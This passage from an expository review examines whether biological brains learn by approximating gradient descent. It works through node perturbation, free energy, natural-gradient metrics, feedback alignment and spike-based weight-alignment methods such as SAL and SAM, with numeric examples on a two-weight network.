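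Schmidt-Hieber (2023), in *Interpreting learning in biological neural networks as zero-order optimization method*, models how such a signal could act at synapses between spiking neurons. (A zero-order method uses values of the loss but never its derivatives.) The model starts from spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the well-known finding that a synapse strengthens if an incoming spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weakens if it arrives just after. The model multiplies this change by the reward minus the expected reward, and by the synapse's current weight.

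Spike timing in this model is already random, so neurons don't need a separate mechanism to perturb their own activity. The effect of an incoming spike fades with time, so a spike that arrives shortly before the receiving neuron reaches its threshold contributes more than an earlier one. A random arrival time therefore acts like a random change in the weight. Schmidt-Hieber proves that the average weight change follows a modified version of the gradient, evaluated at the randomly shifted weights.

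The proof relies on the strong assumptions that each connection carries exactly one spike per trial and that arrival times are independent. The model uses the previous trial's result as the expected reward, so when an easy input follows a hard one, synapses receive a burst of credit for an improvement they did not cause. The method is a kind of weight perturbation because each synapse has its own source of noise. The paper concedes that most optimization researchers would advise against such methods whenever derivatives are available.

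Dopamine could plausibly carry the loss, and a brain with dopamine as its only learning signal could still follow a gradient on average, though extremely slowly if its network were large. This slowness is the main reason to think that brains, if they optimize anything at all, also have some richer signal.

### The case that brains minimize losses

Nearly any process can be described as optimization, so in 2016 Marblestone and colleagues made two specific claims. The first is that the brain has powerful ways to assign credit through many layers of neurons, so that each neuron's properties can change to serve a global outcome. The second is that the brain has mechanisms that determine which cost functions (their term for losses) each of its networks optimizes, and that evolution and development shape these functions to suit the animal's needs.

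Much of their evidence is that behaviour is close to optimal. For example, people move in ways that use little energy and reduce the risk of injury. This is suggestive, but it does not show how the brain arrived at that behaviour, and evolution could have built in some of the solution.

In machine learning, a person supplies the target, but a young animal is rarely given one. Marblestone and colleagues propose that brains generate their own losses, which differ between areas and change as the animal grows up. A face-recognition area might start with a crude built-in rule that detects faces as two dots above a line, then use those faces as training data for telling expressions apart. A duckling first memorizes what its parent looks like, then uses that memory to generate goals for learning other skills. On this view, most of the losses that matter are errors the brain computes, and reward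 is only one ingredient.

Some of these losses need no teacher. For example, certain forms of Hebb's rule extract the main patterns of variation in a neuron's inputs, which minimizes the error in reconstructing the inputs from the neuron's activity. Marblestone and colleagues do not think such local self-organization is enough to explain how well brains learn, and they regard node perturbation as too slow. They conclude that the brain probably approximates backpropagation, perhaps by several mechanisms in different places.

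*A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), by Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and many co-authors, turned this into a research programme. It recommends that neuroscientists describe a brain area by its objective function, learning rule and architecture, and use these to explain the responses of individual neurons. The approach is appealing because three short descriptions could replace a catalogue of what thousands of cells do.

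One worry is that a theorist can find a loss for almost anything. Many losses share the same best weights, so Bredenberg and Savin warn that one objective can "masquerade" as another. For example, some synapses seem to adjust to keep a cell's excitatory and inhibitory inputs in balance. A theorist could take this balance to be the objective, but it could also be a side effect of a network learning to predict its inputs.

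One response is to infer the objective from data. In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021) assume that each neuron's responses help drive the network towards rewarded states, and infer from recorded activity the reward function that would make this true. The inferred function predicts how the network should adapt if its surroundings or wiring change. These predictions test the function, because a merely convenient formula would probably get them wrong. The method still presupposes that the network is optimizing something.

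### Free energy as a loss the brain could evaluate

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has proposed that all of the brain's losses are a single loss. His free-energy principle bears on whether the brain can measure that loss, because it replaces a quantity the brain supposedly cannot evaluate with one it can.

The quantity that a brain cannot evaluate is surprise, which has a technical meaning here. If the brain has a model of how causes in the world produce sensory inputs, the surprise of an input s is −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability of that input under the model. An input that the model considers unlikely has high surprise. To find p(s), one has to add up the probability of the input over every possible cause z:

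p(s) = Σ_z p(z) × p(s given z)

Free energy avoids that sum by using the brain's current beliefs about the causes, which we can write as probabilities q(z):

F = Σ_z q(z) × ln [ q(z) / (p(z) × p(s given z)) ]

F equals the surprise plus a gap that measures how far q is from the best possible beliefs given the input. The gap is never negative, so F is an upper bound on the surprise, and lowering F lowers that bound.

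Suppose you hear a knocking sound at night that is either the wind (prior probability 0.9) or a visitor (0.1). The wind makes this sound with probability 0.1, and a visitor with probability 0.8. Then p(s) = 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17, and the surprise, −ln p(s), is 1.772. If your beliefs stay at 0.9 and 0.1, the free energy is 2.095. If you shift to even odds, it falls to 1.774, just above the surprise, because even odds are close to the best beliefs, which are 0.53 for the wind and 0.47 for a visitor.

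In the example, surprise takes only one addition because there are two causes. With 100 causes that may each be present or absent, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, too many for the brain to compute. Free energy avoids this problem if the beliefs and the model are simple enough for the averages over q to take little computation. F then depends only on the input, the model and the beliefs, all of which the brain has.

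That means a brain could in principle measure free energy, but a single synapse could not, since F sums terms from the whole model. A synapse would need its own share of the gradient, and that share would have to depend only on nearby quantities. It largely does in predictive-coding networks, which rest on a Gaussian version of this formula.

The argument also does not show that free energy is the loss brains actually minimize. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) recommends treating it as one powerful class of objective among many, and cites a large comparison in which models with quite different objectives and architectures predicted activity in the brain's visual system about equally well.

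### Learning in monkeys

If learning is optimization, changes in neural activity during learning should look like steps towards a better score. In *How learning unfolds in the brain*, Hennig, Oby and colleagues (2021) think the optimization view is a promising start but describe several ways in which real brains fit it badly.

Their main evidence comes from brain-computer interfaces. Electrodes record about 90 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex, and a formula that the experimenters chose converts the activity into the velocity of a cursor. The monkey gets a reward for reaching a target with the cursor. Once the monkey is good at this, the experimenters change the formula, and the monkey has to find new activity that works. Because the experimenters wrote the formula, they know how any change in any recorded neuron would affect performance. (In most experiments nobody knows this, though a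 study in mice has used a similar trick with an experimenter-set reward.)

The random fluctuations of neurons in the motor cortex rise and fall together in stable patterns. These patterns changed little within a day of practice, even when changing them would have helped. The monkeys learned a new formula more easily if it used the existing patterns.

Correlated fluctuations bias node perturbation, because its derivation assumed independent nudges. Suppose that two neurons have error signals of 0.8 and −0.2, and that their fluctuations have a correlation of 0.5. Each neuron's estimate then adds half of the other's error signal to its own. The average estimates become 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2, so the second neuron moves the wrong way, however many trials it averages over. Hennig and colleagues note that a brain could undo the bias only by accounting for the correlations. Together,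 the two neurons still improve the score, because the first neuron's gain (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) outweighs the second's loss (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

A second difficulty is that several learning processes seem to run at the same time. When people learn to reach for an object, some of the changes depend on seeing the error in their movement, and others depend only on whether the attempt succeeded. In the monkeys, changes over a few hours and changes over several weeks improved different aspects of performance, and only the slow changes produced new patterns of neural activity. Each process may have its own objective. The learner's objective may also differ from the teacher's. Someone who teaches a child the names of animals wants the child to name them correctly, but a different objective may drive the changes in the child's brain.

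Finally, much of the change in neural activity during learning is unrelated to the task. In one of the interface experiments, large shifts in activity followed pauses and changes of formula, regardless of which way the monkey was trying to move the cursor. Hennig and colleagues suggest that such shifts, which may reflect arousal or fatigue, can make up most of the change in activity during learning. In an artificial network that learns by gradient descent, every weight update is computed to reduce the loss on the task.

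None of this refutes the optimization view, and in one respect it makes the view harder to refute. If activity changes in a way that increases a proposed loss, a theorist can always attribute the change to an unrelated process. To rule out a loss, an experimenter has to measure the unrelated changes separately, for example by tracking the animal's pupils as a sign of arousal.

### Has plasticity research always been about gradients?

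In a 2023 article, *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients*, Blake Richards and Konrad Kording defend gradients as learning signals. They argue that neuroscientists study plasticity to find out how it improves performance, and that any system that improves through small changes must change in a direction that correlates with the gradient of its performance. Hebb's rule, for instance, resembles backpropagation in leaving a synapse unchanged if its input was silent. On this view, physiologists have been looking for approximations to gradients all along without saying so.

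The mathematical step is correct, and it is the condition from the previous section, that a weight change must have a positive overlap with the descent direction. But this condition is very weak, because whenever a direction fails it, the opposite direction meets it, so half of all possible small changes qualify. In the small network, backpropagation raises both weights. Raising w1 by 0.01 and lowering w2 by 0.015 also meets the condition, because 0.01 × 0.48 − 0.015 × 0.30 = 0.0003, and the loss falls from 0.18 to about 0.1798. A learning rule could therefore meet the condition while moving w2 the wrong way. Node perturbation with 1,000 neurons also meets it, with weight changes 88 degrees from the descent direction.

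If "following the gradient" is to mean more than this, it should mean following the steepest route. In *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020) explain that the steepest direction is the one in which the loss falls most for a step of fixed length, so it depends on the metric, the rule for measuring length. They compare this with a mountaineer who plans the steepest route on a distorted map. The route crosses the contour lines at right angles on the map but not on the mountain.

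Ordinary gradient descent counts a change of 0.01 in w1 as exactly as long as a change of 0.01 in w2. Synapses might work in percentages instead, so that going from 0.5 to 0.55 is as big a step as going from 0.8 to 0.88. Steepest descent then multiplies each weight's gradient by the square of the weight. With the same learning rate, w1 rises by 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.012 and w2 by 0.1 × 0.64 × 0.30 = 0.019. In backpropagation, w1 got the larger change, and now w2 does. Both updates are steepest descent on the same loss. (Schmidt-Hieber's synapses, in which every change is proportional to the current weight, behave in roughly this percentage fashion.)

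A theory that specifies only a loss therefore does not determine the learning rule. For n weights, the metric contains n(n + 1)/2 adjustable quantities, which is three for the small network and 500,500 for a thousand weights. Surace and colleagues show that a 2007 theory and a 2013 theory of how neurons adjust their excitability started from the same cost function but predicted different changes because they used different metrics. For another theory, of how a synapse adjusts its chance of releasing transmitter and the size of each response, the available data fit the ordinary metric but are probably too few to exclude one based on the energy each change uses. Surace and colleagues propose choosing a metric for a biological reason, such as energy use, and stating it as part of the theory.

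### Natural gradients and the angle to the gradient

Steepest descent under a metric other than the Euclidean one is often called natural gradient descent. In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) prove that any small change that lowers a loss is natural gradient descent for some metric, and they show how to construct that metric.

Hebb's rule shows how this works. With a target of 1, it changes the weights in the proportions g = (0.5, 0.2), while the descent direction is y = (0.48, 0.30). Their overlap is positive, as the previous section showed. The recipe needs a symmetric matrix M that turns g into y, and one that works is

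M = [0.808, 0.38; 0.38, 0.55]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The first row gives 0.808 × 0.5 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the second gives 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.30. M also has the positive determinant and diagonal that a metric requires. So at this moment, Hebb's rule is natural gradient descent on a loss that it knows nothing about. With a target of 0, the overlap is negative, so no metric exists.

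The theorem is therefore true but reveals little about mechanism. Constructing M requires the gradient and the weight change, so a theorist must already know both and cannot use M to predict the next step. Shoji and colleagues say that they are not offering a learning rule. They also extend the result to rules that sometimes raise the loss but lower it over some period, by replacing the loss with its average over that period. For those rules, however, the quantity that falls steadily is an average along the rule's own future path, which is quite different from a loss that the animal or the experimenter would recognize.

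Their more useful contribution may be a way to grade learning rules. The wider the angle between a weight change and the descent direction, the more distorted the metric has to be. They take the least distorted metric under which the weight change is steepest descent, and measure its distortion as the ratio of its largest stretching factor to its smallest. This ratio is 1 for backpropagation and has no upper limit. The table applies this measure to the small network at its starting weights.

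| Weight change | Proportions (w1, w2) | Angle to the descent direction | Least distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.48, 0.30 | 0° | 1 |
| Hebb's rule, target 1 | 0.50, 0.20 | 10° | 1.4 |
| Steepest descent in percentages | 0.12, 0.19 | 26° | 2.6 |
| Backpropagation with the change to w2 reversed | 0.48, −0.30 | 64° | 19 |
| w1 up by 0.01, w2 down by 0.015 | 0.01, −0.015 | 88° | 4,600 |
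| Hebb's rule, target 0 | 0.50, 0.20 | 170° | no metric exists |

Richards and Kording's thesis is compatible with every row of the table except the last, which makes it hard to prove false. A more testable and informative claim would be that real synaptic changes stay within some modest angle of the gradient of a loss specified in advance, under a metric chosen for a stated reason.

### Rules that depart from the gradient

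There is a biological reason to consider reversing the change to w2. Experimenters have found synapses that strengthen when both cells are active and others that weaken under the same conditions, and the difference does not seem to match what gradient descent would require. In *Curl Descent*, Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025) asked what happens to learning when some synapses follow the gradient and others go against it.

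Their simplest case is the small network with the reversed rule for w2. If the steps are very small, the sum of the squares of the two weights stays constant, here at 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89. The output, w1 × w2, can never exceed half of that, or 0.445, so it never reaches the target of 1. The output rises a little from 0.4 and the loss falls, but then the weights go round in a circle forever. If the weights start at w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1.8 instead, the same rule reaches the target, and the weights settle at about 0.56 and 1.78. The rule lowers the loss wherever w2 is larger than w1 in size and raises it wherever w1 is larger.

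This rule is not ordinary gradient descent on any loss function, because gradient descent only goes downhill and cannot return to where it started. No choice of metric would make it gradient descent over the whole space of weights either. Ninou and colleagues present this as a challenge to the view that effective learning must follow a gradient. The result conflicts less with Shoji and colleagues than it seems to, because the recipe for M applies on successful runs, where the loss falls, and does not apply on runs that circle, where the network does not learn. The example does show that a rule can be useful without being designed, or well described, as the gradient of anything.

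In larger simulated networks, the effect depended on where the reversed synapses were. Reversals among the connections into the hidden layer made the weights fluctuate chaotically and ruined performance, unless the hidden layer was more than about three times as large as the input. Networks tolerated reversals among the output connections much better. In nonlinear networks with 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, reversing one of the 1,010 weights made learning faster than gradient descent, apparently because it helped the weights leave flat regions where the gradient is close to zero. These networks were small, with one hidden layer, a single output and random inputs, so the speed-up may not carry over to brains. Ninou and colleagues also accept that opposite signs need not rule out gradient descent, since gradient descent requires them in some circuits.

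However, the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI) reports simulations in which gradient-like learning evolved from scratch under evolutionary dynamics that never computed a gradient. If this result holds in more realistic settings, evolution might have arrived at something close to gradient descent without any special machinery for it.

Scott and Frank (2024), in *Beyond gradients*, question whether a brain would benefit from following the gradient. The gradient for the current task does not reflect earlier tasks, which is one source of catastrophic forgetting. They trained a one-layer network on 80 random associations, one after another. Plain gradient descent learned each association, then partly overwrote it while learning the next. Their alternative detects when an input is new and removes from each weight change the part that would alter the network's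 responses to earlier inputs. With this method, the weights ended close to the best ones for all 80 associations together, whereas gradient descent moved them further away.

Scott and Frank's rule deliberately departs from the gradient of the current task to reduce the total loss over all the tasks. Whether it follows a gradient depends on which loss one considers, and the synapse has access to neither. The rule also still starts from an error signal for each neuron. They leave open how that signal reaches the neuron, so the rule would work with any method of delivery.

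## Delivering error signals without copying weights

In the small network, backpropagation gives the hidden neuron an error signal of 0.48, which is the output error, 0.6, multiplied by w2, 0.8. A nerve fibre could plausibly carry the 0.6 back from the output, but multiplying it by 0.8 is the hard part.

The synapse with strength 0.8 passes signals in one direction only, so the error cannot return through it. Some molecules do travel back along axons to the cell body, but Lillicrap and colleagues point out that they move orders of magnitude too slowly to support this kind of learning. The error therefore needs a second fibre with its own synapse on the hidden neuron. If that synapse has strength B, the hidden neuron receives B × 0.6, which equals 0.48 only if B is 0.8.

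Even if B matched w2 by chance, the match would not last. After one step of learning, w2 is 0.83, so B would have to rise to 0.83 too, although the two synapses sit on different cells. If 1,000 hidden neurons feed 1,000 output neurons, a million pairs of synapses have to stay matched. Grossberg raised this weight transport problem in 1987. Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, add that copying a synapse's strength would not be enough. Neurons differ in size and shape, so the same synapse can have a larger effect on one cell than on another, and the effects have to match.

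So either learning has to work without a match, or the feedback synapses have to find the match using signals they can sense.

### Random feedback weights

In 2016, Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn with a random, fixed B. Their algorithm, feedback alignment, trains the output weights as backpropagation does but uses B in place of w2 to send the error to the hidden layer.

With B = 0.3, the hidden neuron of the small network receives a signal of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. At a learning rate of 0.1, w1 rises by 0.018 instead of 0.048, and w2 rises by 0.03 as before. The loss falls from 0.18 to about 0.162, compared with 0.149 for backpropagation. The step helps because B and w2 have the same sign. With many neurons, the step helps if the vector of feedback signals lies within 90 degrees of the vector that backpropagation would send.

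A random B has the wrong sign about half the time, so this doesn't yet explain why the method works. The explanation is that learning changes the forward weights until they suit B. Write e for the output error. If the steps are very small, the two weights change at these rates:

dw1/dt = B × e

dw2/dt = w1 × e

Multiplying the first equation by w1/B makes its right-hand side w1 × e, the same as in the second equation. Its left-hand side becomes the rate of change of w1²/(2B). So w2 and w1²/(2B) always change by the same amount, and

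w2 − w1²/(2B) = constant

for as long as learning continues, whatever the error does. As w1 grows in size, w1²/(2B) moves further from zero in the direction of B's sign, and w2 has to move with it. No signal goes directly from B to w2's synapse. B affects w1, w1 determines the hidden activity, and the hidden activity affects w2.

Here the constant is 0.8 − 0.25/0.6 = 0.383, and the output reaches the target when w1 is about 0.75 and w2 is about 1.33. Backpropagation from the same start ends with w1 at about 0.91 and w2 at about 1.10. Both pairs multiply to 1, so both solve the task.

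Learning goes less smoothly with B = −0.3. The hidden neuron receives −0.18, so w1 falls. The output drops from 0.4 to −0.4, and the loss climbs from 0.18 to 0.98. But w1 keeps falling, and once it is negative it drives w2 below zero too. The weights settle at about −1.12 and −0.89, which again multiply to 1. The network recovers only because its neurons are linear. If the hidden neuron had a rectified activation function, which outputs zero for any negative total, w1 would stop at zero. The neuron's output and slope would then both be zero, so neither weight would change and the network's output would stay at 0.

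Small starting weights avoid this. If a network with one input, one output and many linear hidden neurons starts with every weight at zero, the weight into hidden neuron i becomes s × Bᵢ, where Bᵢ is the neuron's feedback weight and s is the error summed over time. The weight out of it becomes s² × Bᵢ/2. The outgoing weights are proportional to the feedback weights, so the feedback signals point in exactly the same direction as backpropagation's. Larger starting weights delay this alignment because the learned changes take longer to outweigh them.

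Lillicrap and colleagues also showed this indirect route by training the layers in turn. They adjusted the hidden layer's incoming weights while freezing the output weights, then did the reverse. When they trained the incoming weights again, the random feedback had become useful and the error fell.

On a simple linear task, feedback alignment reduced the loss as fast as backpropagation, while a broadcast reward was slow. The angle between feedback alignment's signals and backpropagation's started near 90 degrees and shrank, though never to zero. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, feedback alignment misclassified 2.1% of the test digits and backpropagation 2.4%. Feedback alignment's error was still 2.4% with half of the forward and half of the feedback connections removed at random, which left any given hidden neuron and output neuron with only a 25% chance of being connected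 in both directions. A version with noisy, spike-like neurons in three hidden layers, where forward and feedback signals flowed at the same time, had an error of 1.8%.

So learning in these networks did not need matching weights, which was a surprise in 2016. This weakened the objection considerably, because random feedback synapses are about the least demanding wiring possible.

### Direct feedback and larger networks

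In a deeper network, ordinary feedback alignment passes the error back one layer at a time through random weights at each stage. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every hidden layer, using separate fixed random weights for each. This is appealing as a biological model because the feedback path doesn't have to copy the layered structure of the forward path.

Direct feedback also loses information. If the small network's input neuron had more layers below it, backpropagation would give it an error signal of 0.24, whereas direct feedback would give it C × 0.6, where C is a fixed random number. If the middle neuron has a rectified activation function and is silent for some input, the input neuron has no influence on the output, and backpropagation correctly gives it an error signal of zero. Direct feedback still gives it C times the output error, so its incoming weights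 change in response to an error it did nothing to cause. A fixed C cannot correct for this, because which neurons are silent varies from input to input.

Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, reuse one small set of weights at every position in the picture. Feedback alignment needs forward weights that can drift towards the feedback weights, but a layer with reused weights cannot come to match an arbitrary set of direct connections. These weaknesses show on larger problems. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) found in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* that variants of feedback alignment fell well behind backpropagation on photographs.

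*Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* reports that feedback alignment gets worse as networks get deeper, even without convolution. Rescaling each layer's output brought some architectures close to backpropagation's performance, but it also complicates the gradient's path, which partly defeats the purpose of feedback alignment.

In the newest tests, Gierlich and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers and three ordinary ones on three sets of images. Backpropagation was the most accurate method on all three, and feedback alignment was the least accurate. They also report that it matters much more for feedback weights to match the forward weights in sign than in size. So a feedback synapse that could learn only whether w2 is positive or negative would close much of the accuracy gap.

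### Feedback weights that learn

Zipser and Rumelhart made an early proposal to keep forward and feedback weights equal by changing both by the same amount at every step. In the small network, w2 changes in proportion to the hidden activity times the output error. If a separate cell holds the output error and sends it to the hidden neuron, the feedback synapse has the error on its sending side and the hidden activity on its receiving side, so the same product is available at both synapses. But equal changes preserve any initial difference between the weights.

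In 1994, John Kolen and Jordan Pollack removed that difference by adding weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small percentage at each step. The equal changes to the two weights cancel when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference shrinks by the same percentage. With w2 = 0.8, B = 0.3 and a decay of 1% per step, the difference of 0.5 halves after 69 steps and is below 0.01 after about 390.

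Decay also pulls the useful weights towards zero. If all the weights in the small network shrink by 1% per step and the learning rate is 0.1, learning stops at an output of 0.9 instead of 1, because an error of 0.1 must remain to offset the decay. Slower decay reduces this error but also slows the closing of the gap between the forward and feedback weights. Gierlich and colleagues also object that real synapses differ and would not change identically in response to identical signals. In their view, the method replaces the problem of transporting weights with the problem of transporting weight changes.

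Weight mirrors, which Akrout and colleagues proposed in 2019, use noise instead. Suppose the hidden neuron jitters by a random amount ξ while no useful signal is passing through the network. The output then jitters by w2 × ξ. A feedback synapse between the two cells can multiply these jitters to get w2 × ξ², which averages to w2 times the variance of the noise. If the synapse accumulates these products and also decays, its weight B ends up proportional to w2. The arithmetic resembles node perturbation, but here each product estimates the weight of one synapse, and the noise never has to pass through the loss. Other hidden neurons also add noise to the output, but their contributions to the product average to zero if the jitters are independent.

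The brain would have to set aside time for this. *BioGrad* (2021) describes a spiking network with a "sleep phase", in which random inputs replace real ones and the network trains its feedback weights one layer at a time. Two other methods estimate forward weights from spikes. Guerguiev, Kording and Richards (2019), in *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment*, compared moments when a neuron barely reached its firing threshold with moments when it barely missed. These moments are otherwise alike, so any difference in what the next neuron does must come from the spike. Networks with these feedback weights outperformed feedback alignment on several image datasets. Ahmad, Ambrogioni and van Gerven (2020), in *Overcoming the Weight Transport Problem via Spike-Timing-Dependent Weight Inference*, relied on spike timing alone. Both methods need experimenters to stimulate a few neurons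 at a time, and it is unclear what would do this in a brain.

### Spike-based Alignment Learning

In July 2026, Gierlich and colleagues, a group led from the University of Bern, published Spike-based Alignment Learning (SAL), which works with individual spikes and needs neither equal changes nor special stimulation. It is a new version of the group's 2024 work. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* describes that earlier result, in which model cortical synapses learned to mirror one another from neural noise.

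A hidden neuron H and an output neuron O are connected by a forward synapse from H to O and a feedback synapse from O to H. Both neurons fire somewhat at random. If the forward synapse is strong and the feedback synapse is weak, O tends to fire soon after H more often than H fires soon after O. The timing of the spikes therefore shows which synapse is stronger, and this information is available at both synapses because each connects the two cells.

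Under SAL, a synapse weakens when its sending neuron fires just before its receiving neuron, and strengthens when the order is reversed. This is the opposite of ordinary spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Suppose that in 100 close pairs of spikes, H fires first 60 times. The feedback synapse, whose sending neuron is O, strengthens 60 times and weakens 40 times, so B grows. As B grows, O triggers H more often and the counts even out. B stops changing on average when the two synapses have equal effects. If both synapses follow the rule, they move to their average, so 0.8 and 0.3 would both go to 0.55. If only the feedback synapse follows it, B goes to 0.8 and w2 can be trained on the task.

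This requires noise, because without random firing a weak synapse might never influence when the other neuron fires, so the timing would not reflect the synapse's strength.

SAL also deals with Dale's law, under which an excitatory neuron cannot make an inhibitory return connection. An excitatory neuron can inhibit another cell by exciting an inhibitory neuron in between. If its direct connection has strength 0.6 and the indirect route contributes −0.9, its total effect is −0.3. Spike timing reflects the total, so SAL matches the totals. It can change the sign of the total by adjusting the direct connection alone.

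Gierlich and colleagues tested the method on networks of increasing size. The one closest to the small network is a chain of two model pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, trained to reproduce the behaviour of another chain with fixed weights. With fixed random feedback, B had the wrong sign in about half the runs. The error then pushed the forward weights away from their targets, as with B = −0.3 above, and the average loss was high. With SAL, when B started with the wrong sign, the forward weight moved away from its target for about five passes through the data, until B changed sign and the weight reversed direction. Over all runs, SAL matched a version that copied the weights.

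The image-recognition test shows only that spike timing can find usable feedback weights in larger networks, not that a large spiking network can learn to recognize images by local rules alone. SAL scored between feedback alignment and backpropagation on all three sets of images, slightly ahead of Kolen and Pollack's method and of Guerguiev's. But a conventional network learned the forward weights by gradient descent, a separate spiking network learned the feedback weights, and the program passed the weights between them before each round. Only the last three layers had learned feedback weights.

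SAL seems to learn fast enough. It needed 320 seconds of spiking per pass through the 50,000 training images, and Gierlich and colleagues estimate that a brain would need about 5,000 seconds to look at them all once. The feedback weight B matches the forward weight imperfectly when model synapses have realistic, drawn-out effects and the two neurons fire at very different rates, but B always ended up with the right sign in the tests.

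SAL is probably the best available answer to the weight-transport objection. It uses only signals at the synapse, and its timing rule resembles one that physiologists have observed in human cortex. Nobody has yet shown that feedback synapses in a living brain use SAL to track forward ones. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) quotes the group's head, Mihai Petrovici, as saying that the goal is "not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers".

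### Circuits that build their own feedback

SAL assumes that each forward connection has a partner running the other way. A group at MIT has dropped this assumption as well. Their circuits use heterosynaptic plasticity, in which signals reaching a cell through some synapses change its other synapses. In the cerebellum, for example, Purkinje cells receive sensory signals through thousands of parallel fibres, and a separate climbing fibre brings a signal that changes the parallel-fibre synapses.

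Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cortical Motif for Learning with Vectorized Errors*, connect a forward stream of neurons to a feedback stream. There are connections within each stream and in both directions between them. All four kinds start out random and all four learn, by rules that multiply two signals and subtract some decay. (An earlier version went by the name SAL too, but has nothing to do with Bern's method. The 2026 name is SAM, for Self-Assembling Motif.)

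The small network shows why this can work. If w1 is held at 0.5 and everything else settles, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 1% per step, w2 stops changing when learning and decay balance. This happens at w2 = 1.43, where the remaining error is 0.286, so the correct hidden error signal is 1.43 × 0.286 = 0.41.

If the error instead reaches the hidden neuron through a feedback neuron with an input weight of −0.5, the feedback neuron's activity is −0.143. Each update changes the strength of the synapse from the feedback neuron to the hidden neuron by 0.1 × (hidden activity) × (feedback activity) and decays it by 1%, so the strength settles at −0.71. The hidden neuron then receives −0.71 × −0.143 = 0.10. This is a quarter of the correct signal, but it has the right sign even though the feedback neuron's input had the wrong sign. Fixed random feedback of −0.5 would have delivered −0.14.

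The hidden neuron receives a signal with the correct sign because both w2 and v settle at values proportional to the hidden activity times another signal. When that other signal passes through the weight, it is multiplied by itself, and the square is positive. With a weight b in place of −0.5, the hidden neuron receives b² times the correct signal. Liao and colleagues prove a version of this for whole layers, in which the forward weights change by the gradient step multiplied by a matrix that can stretch the step but never reverse it.

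One weak point of the proof, which they acknowledge, is its assumption that the connections between the streams have settled, as v did here, or at least change slowly compared with the forward weights. The small network receives the same input repeatedly, so v settles easily. With many inputs, v settles at an average over all of them, which may not suit any single input well.

In simulations, SAM did as well as backpropagation. The table shows the percentage of test images that small, fully connected networks classified correctly. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 are sets of photographs.

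| Method | Feedback weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Copies of the forward weights | 98.44 | 50.36 | 41.00 |
| Feedback alignment | Random and fixed | 97.80 | 47.85 | 39.29 |
| Kolen-Pollack | Learned from equal changes | 98.45 | 48.16 | 40.32 |
| Weight mirror | Learned from noise | 98.40 | 49.35 | 39.48 |
| SAM | Self-assembled | 98.85 | 51.91 | 41.50 |

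I would not read much into SAM's lead. The networks are weak (good convolutional networks get more than 95% on CIFAR-10), and the methods differ by a few percentage points at most. The earlier version, *Self-Assembly of a Biologically Plausible Learning Circuit* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2024), reports choosing the best of 64 combinations of learning rates. The experiments that switch off parts of the circuit are more informative. When only the forward weights could learn, the network did little better than a linear one. Letting the connections from the feedback stream to the forward stream learn gave the largest single improvement. Replacing the separate feedback signals with one shared number per layer made learning much worse, which is consistent with the node perturbation arithmetic.

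SAM also works when the feedback stream has more neurons than the forward one, and accuracy improved as the feedback stream grew to several times the forward stream's width. This arrangement fits anatomy better than schemes that pair every forward neuron with a feedback neuron.

Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025), in *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*, make the much broader claim that almost any circuit with two-signal rules of this kind will learn by gradient. The weights carrying one of the signals have to settle, and the resulting signals have to agree in sign across neurons, because otherwise some neurons go down the gradient while others go up it. They tested this on 100 circuits with four hidden layers, each with a random 70% of the possible connections, and gradient-like learning emerged in these too. Another network learned with an activation function that rises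 in steps and so has no useful slope, but backpropagation could train only its last layer.

In October 2026, the MIT group argued in *PNAS* that a model's ability to organize itself, including the machinery that changes its connections, is a crucial measure of biological plausibility (Michalowski, 2026, *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*). As Qianli Liao puts it, the brain "doesn't have an external designer or architect".

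The argument has some force because Bredenberg and Savin's requirements exclude wiring that brains are known to lack but don't cover how the wiring develops. A model that starts learning with a million perfectly matched synapses might meet every requirement and still be impossible for an embryo to grow. Self-organization also changes the question about weight transport to whether simple growth rules lead to useful feedback, and matched weights are only one way to make feedback useful.

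But self-organization is a matter of degree. In SAM, the researchers supply the layers, the division into two streams, a module that computes the output error, and the order of signals, forward first and then feedback. Genes also specify a good deal of the brain's initial structure, and evolution could have built in part of a learning circuit, so needing some innate wiring does not by itself make a model implausible. A model that does organize itself may still be implausible, because it can do so by rules that no animal uses. Self-organization therefore seems useful as an additional requirement but not as a replacement for the others. Recordings are needed to determine whether cortex has all four kinds of learning connection that SAM predicts.

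### Errors that arrive later

Besides reaching the right synapses, an error signal in many tasks has to be linked to earlier events. For example, a wrong word at the end of a sentence may be due to something the speaker heard at the beginning.

Suppose the hidden neuron leaks, so that it keeps half of its activity from one time step to the next and adds any new input. The input is 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, and the network should output 1 at the third step. With w1 = 0.5, the hidden activity is 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. The output is 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1, and the error is 0.9.

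Backpropagation through time treats the three steps as three layers of a network and runs the error backward through them. The error signal is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 at step 3 and halves at each earlier step, to 0.36 at step 2 and 0.18 at step 1. Only step 1 had an input, so w1 changes by 0.1 × 1 × 0.18 = 0.018.

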